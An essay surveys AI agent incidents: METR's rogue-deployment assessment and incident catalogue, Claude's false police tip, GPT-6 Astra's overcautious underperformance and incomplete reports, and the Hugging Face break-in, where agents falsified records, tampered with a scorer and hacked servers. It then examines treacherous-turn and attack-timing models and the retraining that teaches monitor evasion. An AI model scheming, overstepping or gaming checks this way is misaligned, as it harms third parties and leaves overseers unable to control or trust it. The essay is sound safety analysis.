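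METR wanted to judge whether these agents could have started a rogue deployment. It organised the evidence like a criminal investigation, under means (what harmful actions an agent could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts would get past the company's safeguards).

In a separate exercise to help assess whether models have the opportunity to go rogue, Anthropic let an outside expert work inside the company for three weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, his task was to imagine that he was an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without being caught. A human attacker can reveal holes in the defences that current models may not be clever enough to find.

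METR also maintains a catalogue of cases, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. It has 44 entries from three sources:

- METR's own tests of the companies' models supplied 18. It chose the most interesting from a much larger number, having found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.
- Public documents supplied 24, mostly from real use. Anthropic's reports on its new models account for 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post for the other three.
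- Companies in the assessment shared two more anonymously.

METR scored each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task (overreach) and what it did to hide this (deception). In 25 cases the agent did both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

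That conclusion rests only on incidents that were detected and reported. If an agent had successfully erased its traces, the incident wouldn't be in the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or didn't report. The catalogue also can't show whether deliberate misconduct has replaced confused mistakes, because METR collected only deliberate acts. An agent that accidentally deleted the wrong folder would be excluded, however much damage it did.

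METR judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. A small deployment might be a few agents using spare computing power that nobody was watching. A robust one would have to survive a determined effort to shut it down, which METR thought was well beyond anything the agents had shown they could do. This fits titotal's view that an AI might be able to attempt an escape long before it could succeed at anything larger.

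The judgment applies to agents from February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardened network supports that expectation for hacking, but a group of agents would also need other skills to survive while people were hunting for it.

METR acknowledges the limits of its arrangement with the companies. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have withdrawn without the public ever knowing. Companies could also redact or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant. Because METR needs to keep good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the main conclusion,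 and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. However, no company had the right to approve the final report, a condition METR had not always secured before. Most of these compromises tend to make the companies look better than they are, so it is reasonable to read the report as a cautious account of the danger at the time.

### Mistakes and workarounds

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In an automated process run by the company, Claude Haiku 4.5 visited randomly selected web pages, made up example tasks and carried them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time.

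The site's filter marked the message as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police still complained about the delay.

The false tip Claude submitted about an unsolved murder looks more like a mistake than a lie. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences. The Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* explains that the instructions did not expressly forbid sending forms. Claude left the name and contact fields blank, as one would expect from an agent that was following its list of prohibitions and filling in what it took to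 be a practice form with plausible text. It did not understand that the people receiving the form would treat it as real.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a separate case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. Claude may have expected another confirmation page, an ordinary mistake that people also make when shopping online, or it may have known that the button would submit the form and ignored its instructions. The website's records would be identical either way, so only Claude's written reasoning could show which happened, and only if that reasoning was complete.

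Anthropic classes most of the behaviours it found as "persistence", which is separate from both accidental kinds. It means that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A clearer instruction would probably have prevented the police tip, but an agent that works around restrictions has already understood the instruction and needs different training. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also says the impact was limited, but that the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become stronger.

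Persistence is awkward to train away because customers pay for it. An agent that gave up at every obstacle would never finish a day-long task. OpenAI ran into the same problem with a model built for long tasks that a limited number of staff could use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that it failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use.

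An agent can also do less than it is able to. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been quietly underperforming on safety research. Researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist, according to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no gap. OpenAI found no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Its simplest explanation is that the model was over-cautious about work that seemed ethically doubtful but didn't openly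 refuse. When OpenAI set aside every run in which the model's reasoning had expressed even brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 percentage points, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Anyone looking only at the results would have thought the model incompetent, and one researcher's project made no progress for days until they switched to another model.

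Agents' reports on their own work are therefore a poor guide to what went wrong, and they may be getting worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the models' safety documentation, thezvi notes that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If this continues, mistakes will become harder to tell apart from workarounds, and the workarounds will become more skilful.

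### Why lists of incidents give no rates

Agents deceived people in 25 of METR's 44 cases of misbehaviour, or 57%. Calculating how often agents deceive people across all runs would require a count of every run in which an incident could have happened, including the enormous number in which nothing did.

Even with that count, a list gives only the incidents that somebody noticed and published. Roughly:

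Listed incidents = runs × chance of an incident per run × share noticed × share published

Suppose a company runs AI agents a million times and 40 incidents appear on a list. The chance of an incident per run is 1 in 25,000 if people notice and publish every incident, but 1 in 2,500 if they notice and publish only a tenth of them, and the list would look the same in both cases. A longer list next year might mean that agents had become worse, or that companies were using more of them or had bought better monitoring.

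METR's list depends especially heavily on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's own reports supplied 21 of the 44 incidents, and 13 of those came from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models may misbehave more than others, or Anthropic may report more of their misbehavior.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which the model reached the open internet from inside the test environment (Fortune, 2026). That is about one in 47,000 runs. This rate is much more informative than a list of incidents, but it covers only one kind of incident and pools models and tests that may have had very different risks. Anthropic notes that the runs with incidents involved three models and lacked the usual safeguards against misuse, so the rate doesn't describe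 what customers experience either.

Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour produce much higher rates. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% figure is compatible with the rate of one in 47,000 because the test uses a situation chosen to tempt the model, while the lower rate comes from a large collection of mostly uneventful runs.

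How much a score of 0% shows also depends on the number of runs. If a model's true rate were 3% in each independent run, the chance of seeing no incident in 100 runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 100 runs without an incident can rule out rates much above 3%, but not a rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such runs. The result also applies only to the kind of temptation in the test, and GPT-6 Astra did overstep in AISI's simulations, which used other kinds.

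## What did the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. The agents were skilled and well organised, and they were acting on a false belief about how OpenAI would mark the exercises. The break-in is the clearest public case so far of AI agents being confused and dangerous at once, and it prompted both Anthropic's search and OpenAI's new test. Investigators could follow events almost hour by hour because the agents wrote down their reasoning and sent one another messages. That record shows how the failure developed, which lists and rates leave out.

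OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their 2026 paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

### A test with impossible questions

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a target program and names one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to reach a hidden piece of data called a flag, which it submits as proof. The test's makers didn't intend any tasks to be impossible, but they estimate that for 30–40% of the targets, the named flaw isn't serious enough to give access to the flag.

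From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI said this model was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", in a description quoted by CyberScoop. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

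Each agent was supposed to work alone. On 8 July, one concluded that its task was impossible, realised it could leave notes where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

The behaviour began before the test. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that, during training in May, needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The company believes that such behaviour came from training its models to work in teams.

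Impossible tasks seem to have driven most of the traffic on the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one.

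### The check that did not exist

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the target. A few hours later another agent, which had obtained its own flag properly, confirmed that the method gave the same flag. From then on, every agent on the board could have submitted a correct answer.

The agents held back from submitting the flags they had worked out because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym. They concluded from it that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the flag without using the named flaw. But Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and that the agents could have passed by submitting those flags. OpenAI confirms this and calls the episode a "failed metagame". Days of further work did not improve the agents'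 scores.

The agents' belief was more reasonable than the vending agent's idea that its goods had already arrived, since they got it from the test's own documentation. It lasted because they had no easy way to check it. The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended the run, so an agent that passed could not have told the others.

One false belief then led to more. Agents that had seen the worked-out flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their records and reject anything they did afterwards. Many set out to falsify those records, but they showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, where they openly discussed the plan. A scorer that could read the whole transcript would have found the plan along with the falsified records, so the scheme might well have failed even if the check had been real.

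### Division of labour and sacrificed runs

Hundreds of agents worked on three large projects: replacing the targets with easier ones they had written themselves, falsifying the records, and tampering with the scorer. One agent did much of the coordinating. It had received notes from the agent that started the board, which had the same task but a much smaller budget, and it went on to send hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

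The agents also developed rules that let them reserve shared resources with a "hold" and stop a risky plan with a "veto". After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. To learn about the scorer, for instance, an agent had to submit its answer and leave behind a small program that would report to the board after the agent's run ended. A mistake could make the agent fail, and success helped only the others. Agents recruited volunteers for this work, usually ones with little budget left. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours but gave in when another agent argued that the result would "save hundreds". Several volunteers crashed their own runs. The experiments revealed some information, including part of the command that started the scorer, and the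 investigators think the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

The agents themselves used the word "sacrifice", which somewhat overstates what they did. The volunteers risked a test score, and many already thought of themselves as poisoned, so they had little to lose. The agent that invented the reporting program backed out minutes before submitting. It had estimated that its experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. Still, the investigators noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work, and many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

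### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Hugging Face hosts records of AI models attempting similar tests, and some agents looked to these for clues about how the scoring worked. The effort stayed minor until 11 July, when an agent found a way into part of the company's systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in all.

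The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters, according to the interviewer in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. The damage was local, but defence was only part of what ended the intrusion. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

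At first, outsiders assumed that the agents wanted the answers. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* described an AI trying to cheat by hacking a company that might have the answer key. Wijk and colleagues had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
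| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions, and calls agents' attempts to look them up online a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap, since most agents wanted both and it was often unclear why an agent wanted a particular record. But the group could already work out the answers, so solutions can't have been all it was after.

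The agents knew they were out of bounds. Several wrote that they had permission to attack only the test's own target. One acknowledged this but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. When an agent proposed sending a researcher a polite email to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent obeyed, and the hacking continued. Investigators searching the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

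### Effort that led nowhere

Some agents joined the attack because they thought Hugging Face might be hosting the scorer or their targets. The investigators could not work out why they thought so. The chief coordinator sent agents to look for a connection. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest.

Other efforts were just as misguided, and OpenAI writes that "the swarm was not a perfectly coherent intelligence." The virtual machines that ran the agents sometimes reset without explanation, and agents announced patterns based on a few cases. One warned the others to prepare for a wave of resets that didn't come when predicted. Another posted a high-stakes plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent. Agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

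These blunders fit Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become more scattered as models work for longer. The mistake that drove the incident does not, because the agents shared the same wrong idea about the scorer and kept it for days. In the terms of that research, the error was bias rather than variance, so averaging the agents' opinions would not have helped, and a vote would have confirmed the error. The agents weren't independent, since they had read the same paper and were talking to one another, but real agents in a company may share documents and messages too.

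### How reliable the account is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The period OpenAI let them study ended on 13 July, so they did not examine how agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July. Their remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, and they could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had locked it away.

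The team worked from about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They could not read them all in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and report back, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol's analysis contained errors that the team did not notice for some time. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reporting on, and it once described a plainly deceptive act so mildly that its summary was misleading. The team saw no sign that Sol had lied but doubted they would have noticed if it had. At least 96 transcripts also contained small falsifications, which the agents had made while testing their methods.

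These problems affect some findings more than others. The messages can be counted directly. On the final visit, the team traced 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had, whereas the transcripts from the earlier visits had covered only about 30% of the activity. The figure of 700 attackers comes from AI labelling, but attacks are fairly easy to recognise. The figures for motives are less reliable, because they depend on an AI's reading of terse and confusing notes, and the team had no time to check the labels in detail. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is also less reliable, because a biased or dishonest reader would be likely to miss deception.

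### Halfway to takeover, or an exam taken too seriously?

In a personal blog post that week, Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure is her impression of how far the agents' behaviour has moved toward a takeover, not a probability, and nobody has an agreed way to measure that distance.

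Cotra explained her reasons on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Earlier reward hacks took minutes or, at most, hours, while these agents pursued projects for days and seemed willing to take weeks. They collected access and tools in case they proved useful, often without a definite plan. They also took risks for one another. Cotra fears that slightly more capable agents would set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, and she thinks they will probably be able to do so within six months. The deployment could then recruit each new model the company trained, while the company handed more of its research to AI. By the time governments and armies depended on those models, the hidden group might be able to take control.

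The incident is evidence about the start of that chain. It shows that agents will cooperate on a large scale without permission and can get far into a company's systems. Each later step is a forecast. These agents never had to hide from people looking for them, keep themselves running after their budgets ran out, or control anything physical.

OpenAI's technical report explains the agents' actions more simply, as a "byproduct" of trying to solve the test. Reward hacking is an old problem, and OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. The company had also trained the model to persist, and the test offered no good way to give up. In this view, the remedies are fairly ordinary, and developers would avoid rewarding cheating, remove impossible tasks, and teach models to stop. A discussion at Astral Codex Ten quotes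 a description of the incident as a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

Cotra accepts much of this. She thinks the impossible tasks mattered more than the hacking theme, and cites a biology task reported by OpenAI in which an agent that lacked a necessary tool also broke out of confinement to cheat. The two readings differ over what happened once the group had formed. Some agents stopped considering their own tasks and gathered access for the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A drive to finish the task explains how the agents started, but by then they were also pursuing aims they had picked up from one another.

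Even the milder reading is not very comforting. The argument from instrumental goals gave more reason to expect an agent with a short assignment to commit small misdeeds than large ones. These agents had a few days to work and only a test score to gain, yet they broke into another company. Any employer can set an impossible task by accident, and a persistent agent may misjudge what its employer will accept as success.

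Cotra sees one large mitigating factor in how little the agents thought about people. They put enormous effort into fooling an automatic scorer and very little into avoiding human attention. She considers this factor fragile, because the same models can discuss people's motives well when they work as chatbots. The agents had taken their idea of the scorer from a paper, and she thinks that if they had learned from it that people would read the records, they would probably have launched an equally ambitious project to fool people.

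## Would a flawed AI reveal itself too early?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people. If early misaligned systems are usually that careless, people will get plenty of practice on attacks that fail, but none if the systems behave well until nobody can stop them.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how a long run of good results could mislead people. In his story, AI gradually takes over trains, trucks and military drones. Now and then a truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a general AI in an isolated environment, where it behaves better the more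 intelligent they make it, but when they let it out, it turns against them.

In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, a weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough to win, then strikes without warning and pursues its own values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls the best-known version "strategic betrayal". People who discover that an AI is misaligned will often shut it down or modify it, so an AI that wants to avoid both has a reason to seem aligned until it no longer needs to.

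An AI can also make a treacherous turn without a long deception. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. For years the best way to do that is to give good answers and earn money, and its work improves as it gets smarter. Then it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work even better. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, so no test of its honesty would have exposed the problem.

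Ben Goertzel objected that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies soon become hard to maintain. Other writers developed this into a prediction called the "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values gives itself away before it learns to deceive well, because its first lies are as easy to see through as any beginner's.

Stuart Armstrong and a co-author replied that an AI could manipulate people from the start without ever telling a clumsy lie. They imagine a company that trains a system to choose unbiased news, using readers' labels as the measure. The system learns to choose stories that readers call unbiased, whether or not they are. It might discover that one blatantly slanted story makes the twenty around it look fair. It would get better at this with practice without ever starting to lie.

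The newsfeed example shows that an AI can have bad values without making an obvious mistake. But the newsfeed's bias is already present in the stories it shows, and an independent panel that rated them would find it. A commenter on the post suggested a similar check, in which the AI is placed in a test world with toy humans it could manipulate in ways its developers could detect.

Today's language models don't fit Bostrom's story neatly. One critic argues that they are already general and help people because training made them helpful, with no plan to strike later. The agents in July also broke rules while they were too weak to get away with it. Their behavior is good evidence that some systems misbehave openly, but we can't use it to estimate how many others are hiding something, because a successful schemer would look like a well-behaved model.

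### The most overconfident attacker

titotal accepts that some systems may plot in secret, but he expects the worst forecaster among them to attack first, fail and alert everyone. A plotting AI has to judge when it is ready, which means predicting how governments, companies and other AIs would respond to something that has never happened.

His model has a thousand such systems. Each estimates how many years of preparation would give it an 80% chance of winning, prepares for that long and then attacks. The correct answer is 10 years, and the estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds of them lie between 8 and 12.

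Most of these estimates are reasonable, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest. Among a thousand draws from a bell curve, the lowest is on average about 3.24 standard deviations below the centre. That puts the first attack at:

10 − 3.24 × 2 ≈ 3.5 years

When titotal ran the simulation many times, the most common result was about 3.8 years. The average was slightly lower because a few runs contained an extremely low guess. The first attacker did not come close to preparing for long enough in any run.

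Something similar happens when companies bid for an oil field of unknown value. The winner is often the company that overestimated the value the most, even if the bids are accurate on average.

The warning gets weaker with fewer plotters. With ten, the first attack comes at about 6.9 years on average (titotal's most common result was 7.5). With three, it comes at about 8.3 years, and there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them attacks too early.

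titotal also tried a version in which developers release the systems one after another over five years. The preparation a system really needs falls from 10 years to 1 as models improve, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker had moved 7.6 years too soon. Early systems have a head start and are also the worst at judging their chances.

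Rapid improvement can reverse the result. titotal stretched the releases over 50 years, with the preparation needed falling from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation of the systems' estimates falling from 10 years to 0.1. The well-prepared systems won because an early system that underestimated by three standard deviations would still plan to attack only in year 70, while a system released in year 50 would be ready in year 51. When he cut the initial preparation time from 100 years to 70, the same error led to an attack in year 40, which gave people a warning.

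Whether people get a warning therefore depends on how fast AI improves and how badly early systems misjudge their chances. titotal concedes that his argument fails if an AI goes from harmless to overwhelming almost at once, though he considers that extremely unlikely. He adds that weaker systems could still attack before any AI began to improve explosively. Progress in 2026 is fast, which makes a well-prepared first attack more likely, but the blunders of the July agents suggest that AI systems still misjudge their situation badly.

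The model is less convincing about what happens when the overconfident system attacks. titotal expects a system that forecasts badly to be bad at conquest too. But an AI system can be skilled and still have poor judgment, as in the July break-in. An attack launched years too early might still do a lot of damage.

### When the attackers share their mistakes

titotal's thousand systems make their mistakes independently, and the early warning depends on this. Copies of one model, or models that learned from much the same data, would probably misjudge their chances in similar ways.

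Suppose the estimates keep the same average and spread, but any two of them have a correlation of 0.9. Nine-tenths of the variance then comes from an error that all the systems share, and the rest is specific to each system. The total variance is 2² = 4, so the individual part has a variance of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.63 years. The lowest of the thousand estimates is then only 3.24 × 0.63 ≈ 2 years below the group's average, and the expected time of the first attack moves from 3.5 years to about 8.

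The shared error has a standard deviation of about 1.9 years. If it makes every system two years too confident, their estimates average 8 years and the first attack comes at about 6 years. If it makes them all two years too cautious, their estimates average 12 years and the first attack comes at about 10 years, which is how long the attacker needed to prepare.

| Plotting systems | Average time of the first attack | Chance that the first attacker has prepared for the full 10 years |
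|---|---|---|
| 3, independent | 8.3 years | 12.5% |
| 10, independent | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000, independent | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 1,000, correlation of 0.9 | 8 years | About 14% |

So a thousand closely related systems give about as much warning as three unrelated ones. An attack after 8 years is also much more dangerous than one after 3.5, because by then the attacker has done most of the preparation needed for an 80% chance of success. titotal's model doesn't include the chance that a slightly early attack succeeds, which might be fairly high.

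Nobody knows the real correlation, and 0.9 is only an illustration. The correlation is probably high among copies of one model and lower between models from different companies. The July agents, for example, came mostly from a single model and shared one false belief about the scorer for days. The effective number of independent AIs is closer to the number of distinct models than to the number of running copies.

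Cooperation could reduce the number of independent attackers further. titotal doubts that plotting AIs would manage to cooperate. He expects thousands of AIs with different training to produce chaos, in which even a rational system couldn't trust its partners to be rational. An AI might also gain by betraying the conspiracy, and a conspiracy gives people more to detect.

The July incident counts against part of titotal's argument, because the agents cooperated readily and none of them told a person. They used their veto rule badly, but a group with a working veto could stop its most overconfident member from attacking, and titotal relies on that attack to warn everyone. No similar incident has shown that models from rival companies would trust each other, so his doubts about that are still reasonable.

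### When an early attack makes sense

An AI might also attack early without misjudging anything. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on long-term AI risk, explored this in 2018. Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish translation of his chapter, uses a simple rule that he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. If *P* is the AI's estimate of its chance of success and *U* is how much it values each outcome, a rational AI attacks when:

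*P* × *U*(success) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(failure) > *U*(cooperation)

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack is worthwhile:

*P* > (*U*(cooperation) − *U*(failure)) / (*U*(success) − *U*(failure))

To use invented numbers, suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one 0. If continued cooperation is worth 80, the AI should attack only when its chance of success exceeds 80%. If it expects its developer to retire it next month, cooperation might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5% is enough. If failure would leave it no worse off than cooperation, any chance of success is enough.

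This rule also answers the objection that a careful AI would wait until it was almost certain to win. titotal says some might, but there is no reason to expect all of them to. An AI that valued success ten million times as much as cooperation, and lost nothing by failing, would accept a one-in-a-million chance of success. titotal doubts that such fanatical maximisers will exist, but he thinks weaker versions of this reasoning could appear in many kinds of AI.

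Rivals make waiting riskier for an AI. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that an AI with slim chances might still attack if it expected its chances only to get worse. Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of winning today and an 80% chance after five more years of preparation. If there is a 40% risk each year that a rival acts first or that people replace the AI, it has only a 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% chance of lasting five years. Waiting then gives it about a 6% chance of winning, so it should attack now. If the yearly risk is only 10%, waiting gives it about a 47% chance, so it should wait.

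Developers replace their models within months, but an AI hiding its goals would not necessarily rush to act before then. Bostrom notes that it might not mind its own end if it expected a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction deliberately in a reassuring way, so that engineers studying the failure would trust the next system more. That would take an unusually good understanding of the engineers, so an early system is unlikely to do it.

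In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned prototypes of modest ability. Each prototype suspects that a stronger rival is coming, so it attacks despite poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to threaten a catastrophe that could kill ten million people or more. An AI with that much power could fail to take over and still leave governments less able to work together. An early attack can therefore warn people and also damage the institutions that need to respond.

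Sotala suggests that some of these AIs might want only enough independence to resist stronger ones later, rather than a takeover. Their first hostile act could be a quiet escape, which people might mistake for ordinary malware.

According to his list of factors, an AI is more likely to attack if it can hide from retaliation, has allies to protect it, or can hit its targets without destroying its own power supply. It is less likely to attack if its goals are easy to satisfy. Irrationality appears on both sides of the list, since a confused AI might attack when it shouldn't or fail to attack when it should.

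The rule also suggests a way to prevent attacks. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI with less chance of winning also has less motive for conflict. People could weaken the motive further by credibly promising to narrow the gap between what the AI would gain from cooperation and from victory. In the invented example, raising the value of cooperation from 5 to 60 means the AI needs a 60% chance of winning before it attacks. Such a promise would prevent many hopeless attacks, and therefore many of the early warnings that titotal is counting on.

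### What people did after July 2026

A warning is useful only if people notice it, understand it and act on it. titotal thinks people would react even more strongly to an AI that deliberately killed someone than they did to the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Chernobyl disaster. The attacks killed about 3,000 people and changed air travel for decades, and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for a long time despite a death toll he calls surprisingly low.

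People could also become complacent if the first attacks were feeble. titotal thinks this would be a problem only if there were very few rogue AIs, because a series of increasingly strong attacks would be hard to ignore. But in his illustrative story, people dismiss the first escaped AIs as bad malware, and major powers agree to ban most AI development only after an engineered virus kills several thousand people.

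The July incident tested parts of this, and noticing was the weakest step. OpenAI has said its teams saw agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Those smaller warnings did not prevent the larger one in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

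OpenAI responded more vigorously once it understood what had happened. According to Mother Jones, it said it had slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR urged all AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones to establish what motives had driven the misbehaviour and how training had produced them.

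Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the main Western AI companies, had asked the US government to help pace AI progress. He titled the item "After the warning shots come the pleas".

Lawmakers moved more slowly. The Indian Express describes two bipartisan bills in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Both were still proposals in early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, believed the break-in was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and now head of a forecasting group, complained that a corner shop selling hot sandwiches faces more safety rules than a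 company running thousands of agents.

The reaction was considerable for an incident that killed nobody and did only local damage. It also shows that people can respond to a warning without learning all they could from it. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, told the same newspaper that the outside investigation had covered only a small part of the affair. He thought the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity. Investigators of nuclear and aircraft accidents have wider access, despite the trade secrets involved.

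People might also wrongly conclude that smarter systems are safer, as they do in Bostrom's story, where each accident leads to a smarter system that has fewer accidents. GPT-6 Astra's clean record on OpenAI's test for overstepping would reassure the engineers in that story. The improvement may be real, but the model overstepped in AISI's simulations, so we can't tell from OpenAI's test alone.

Armstrong and his co-author warn in a footnote that restarting and adjusting an AI after every alarm, until the alarm stops, would be disastrous. If monitors caught 100 flawed versions of a model and developers retrained them all, retraining might fix 80 and teach the other 20 to avoid whatever the monitors look for. The alarms would stop in all 100 cases, even though 20 versions would still be flawed.

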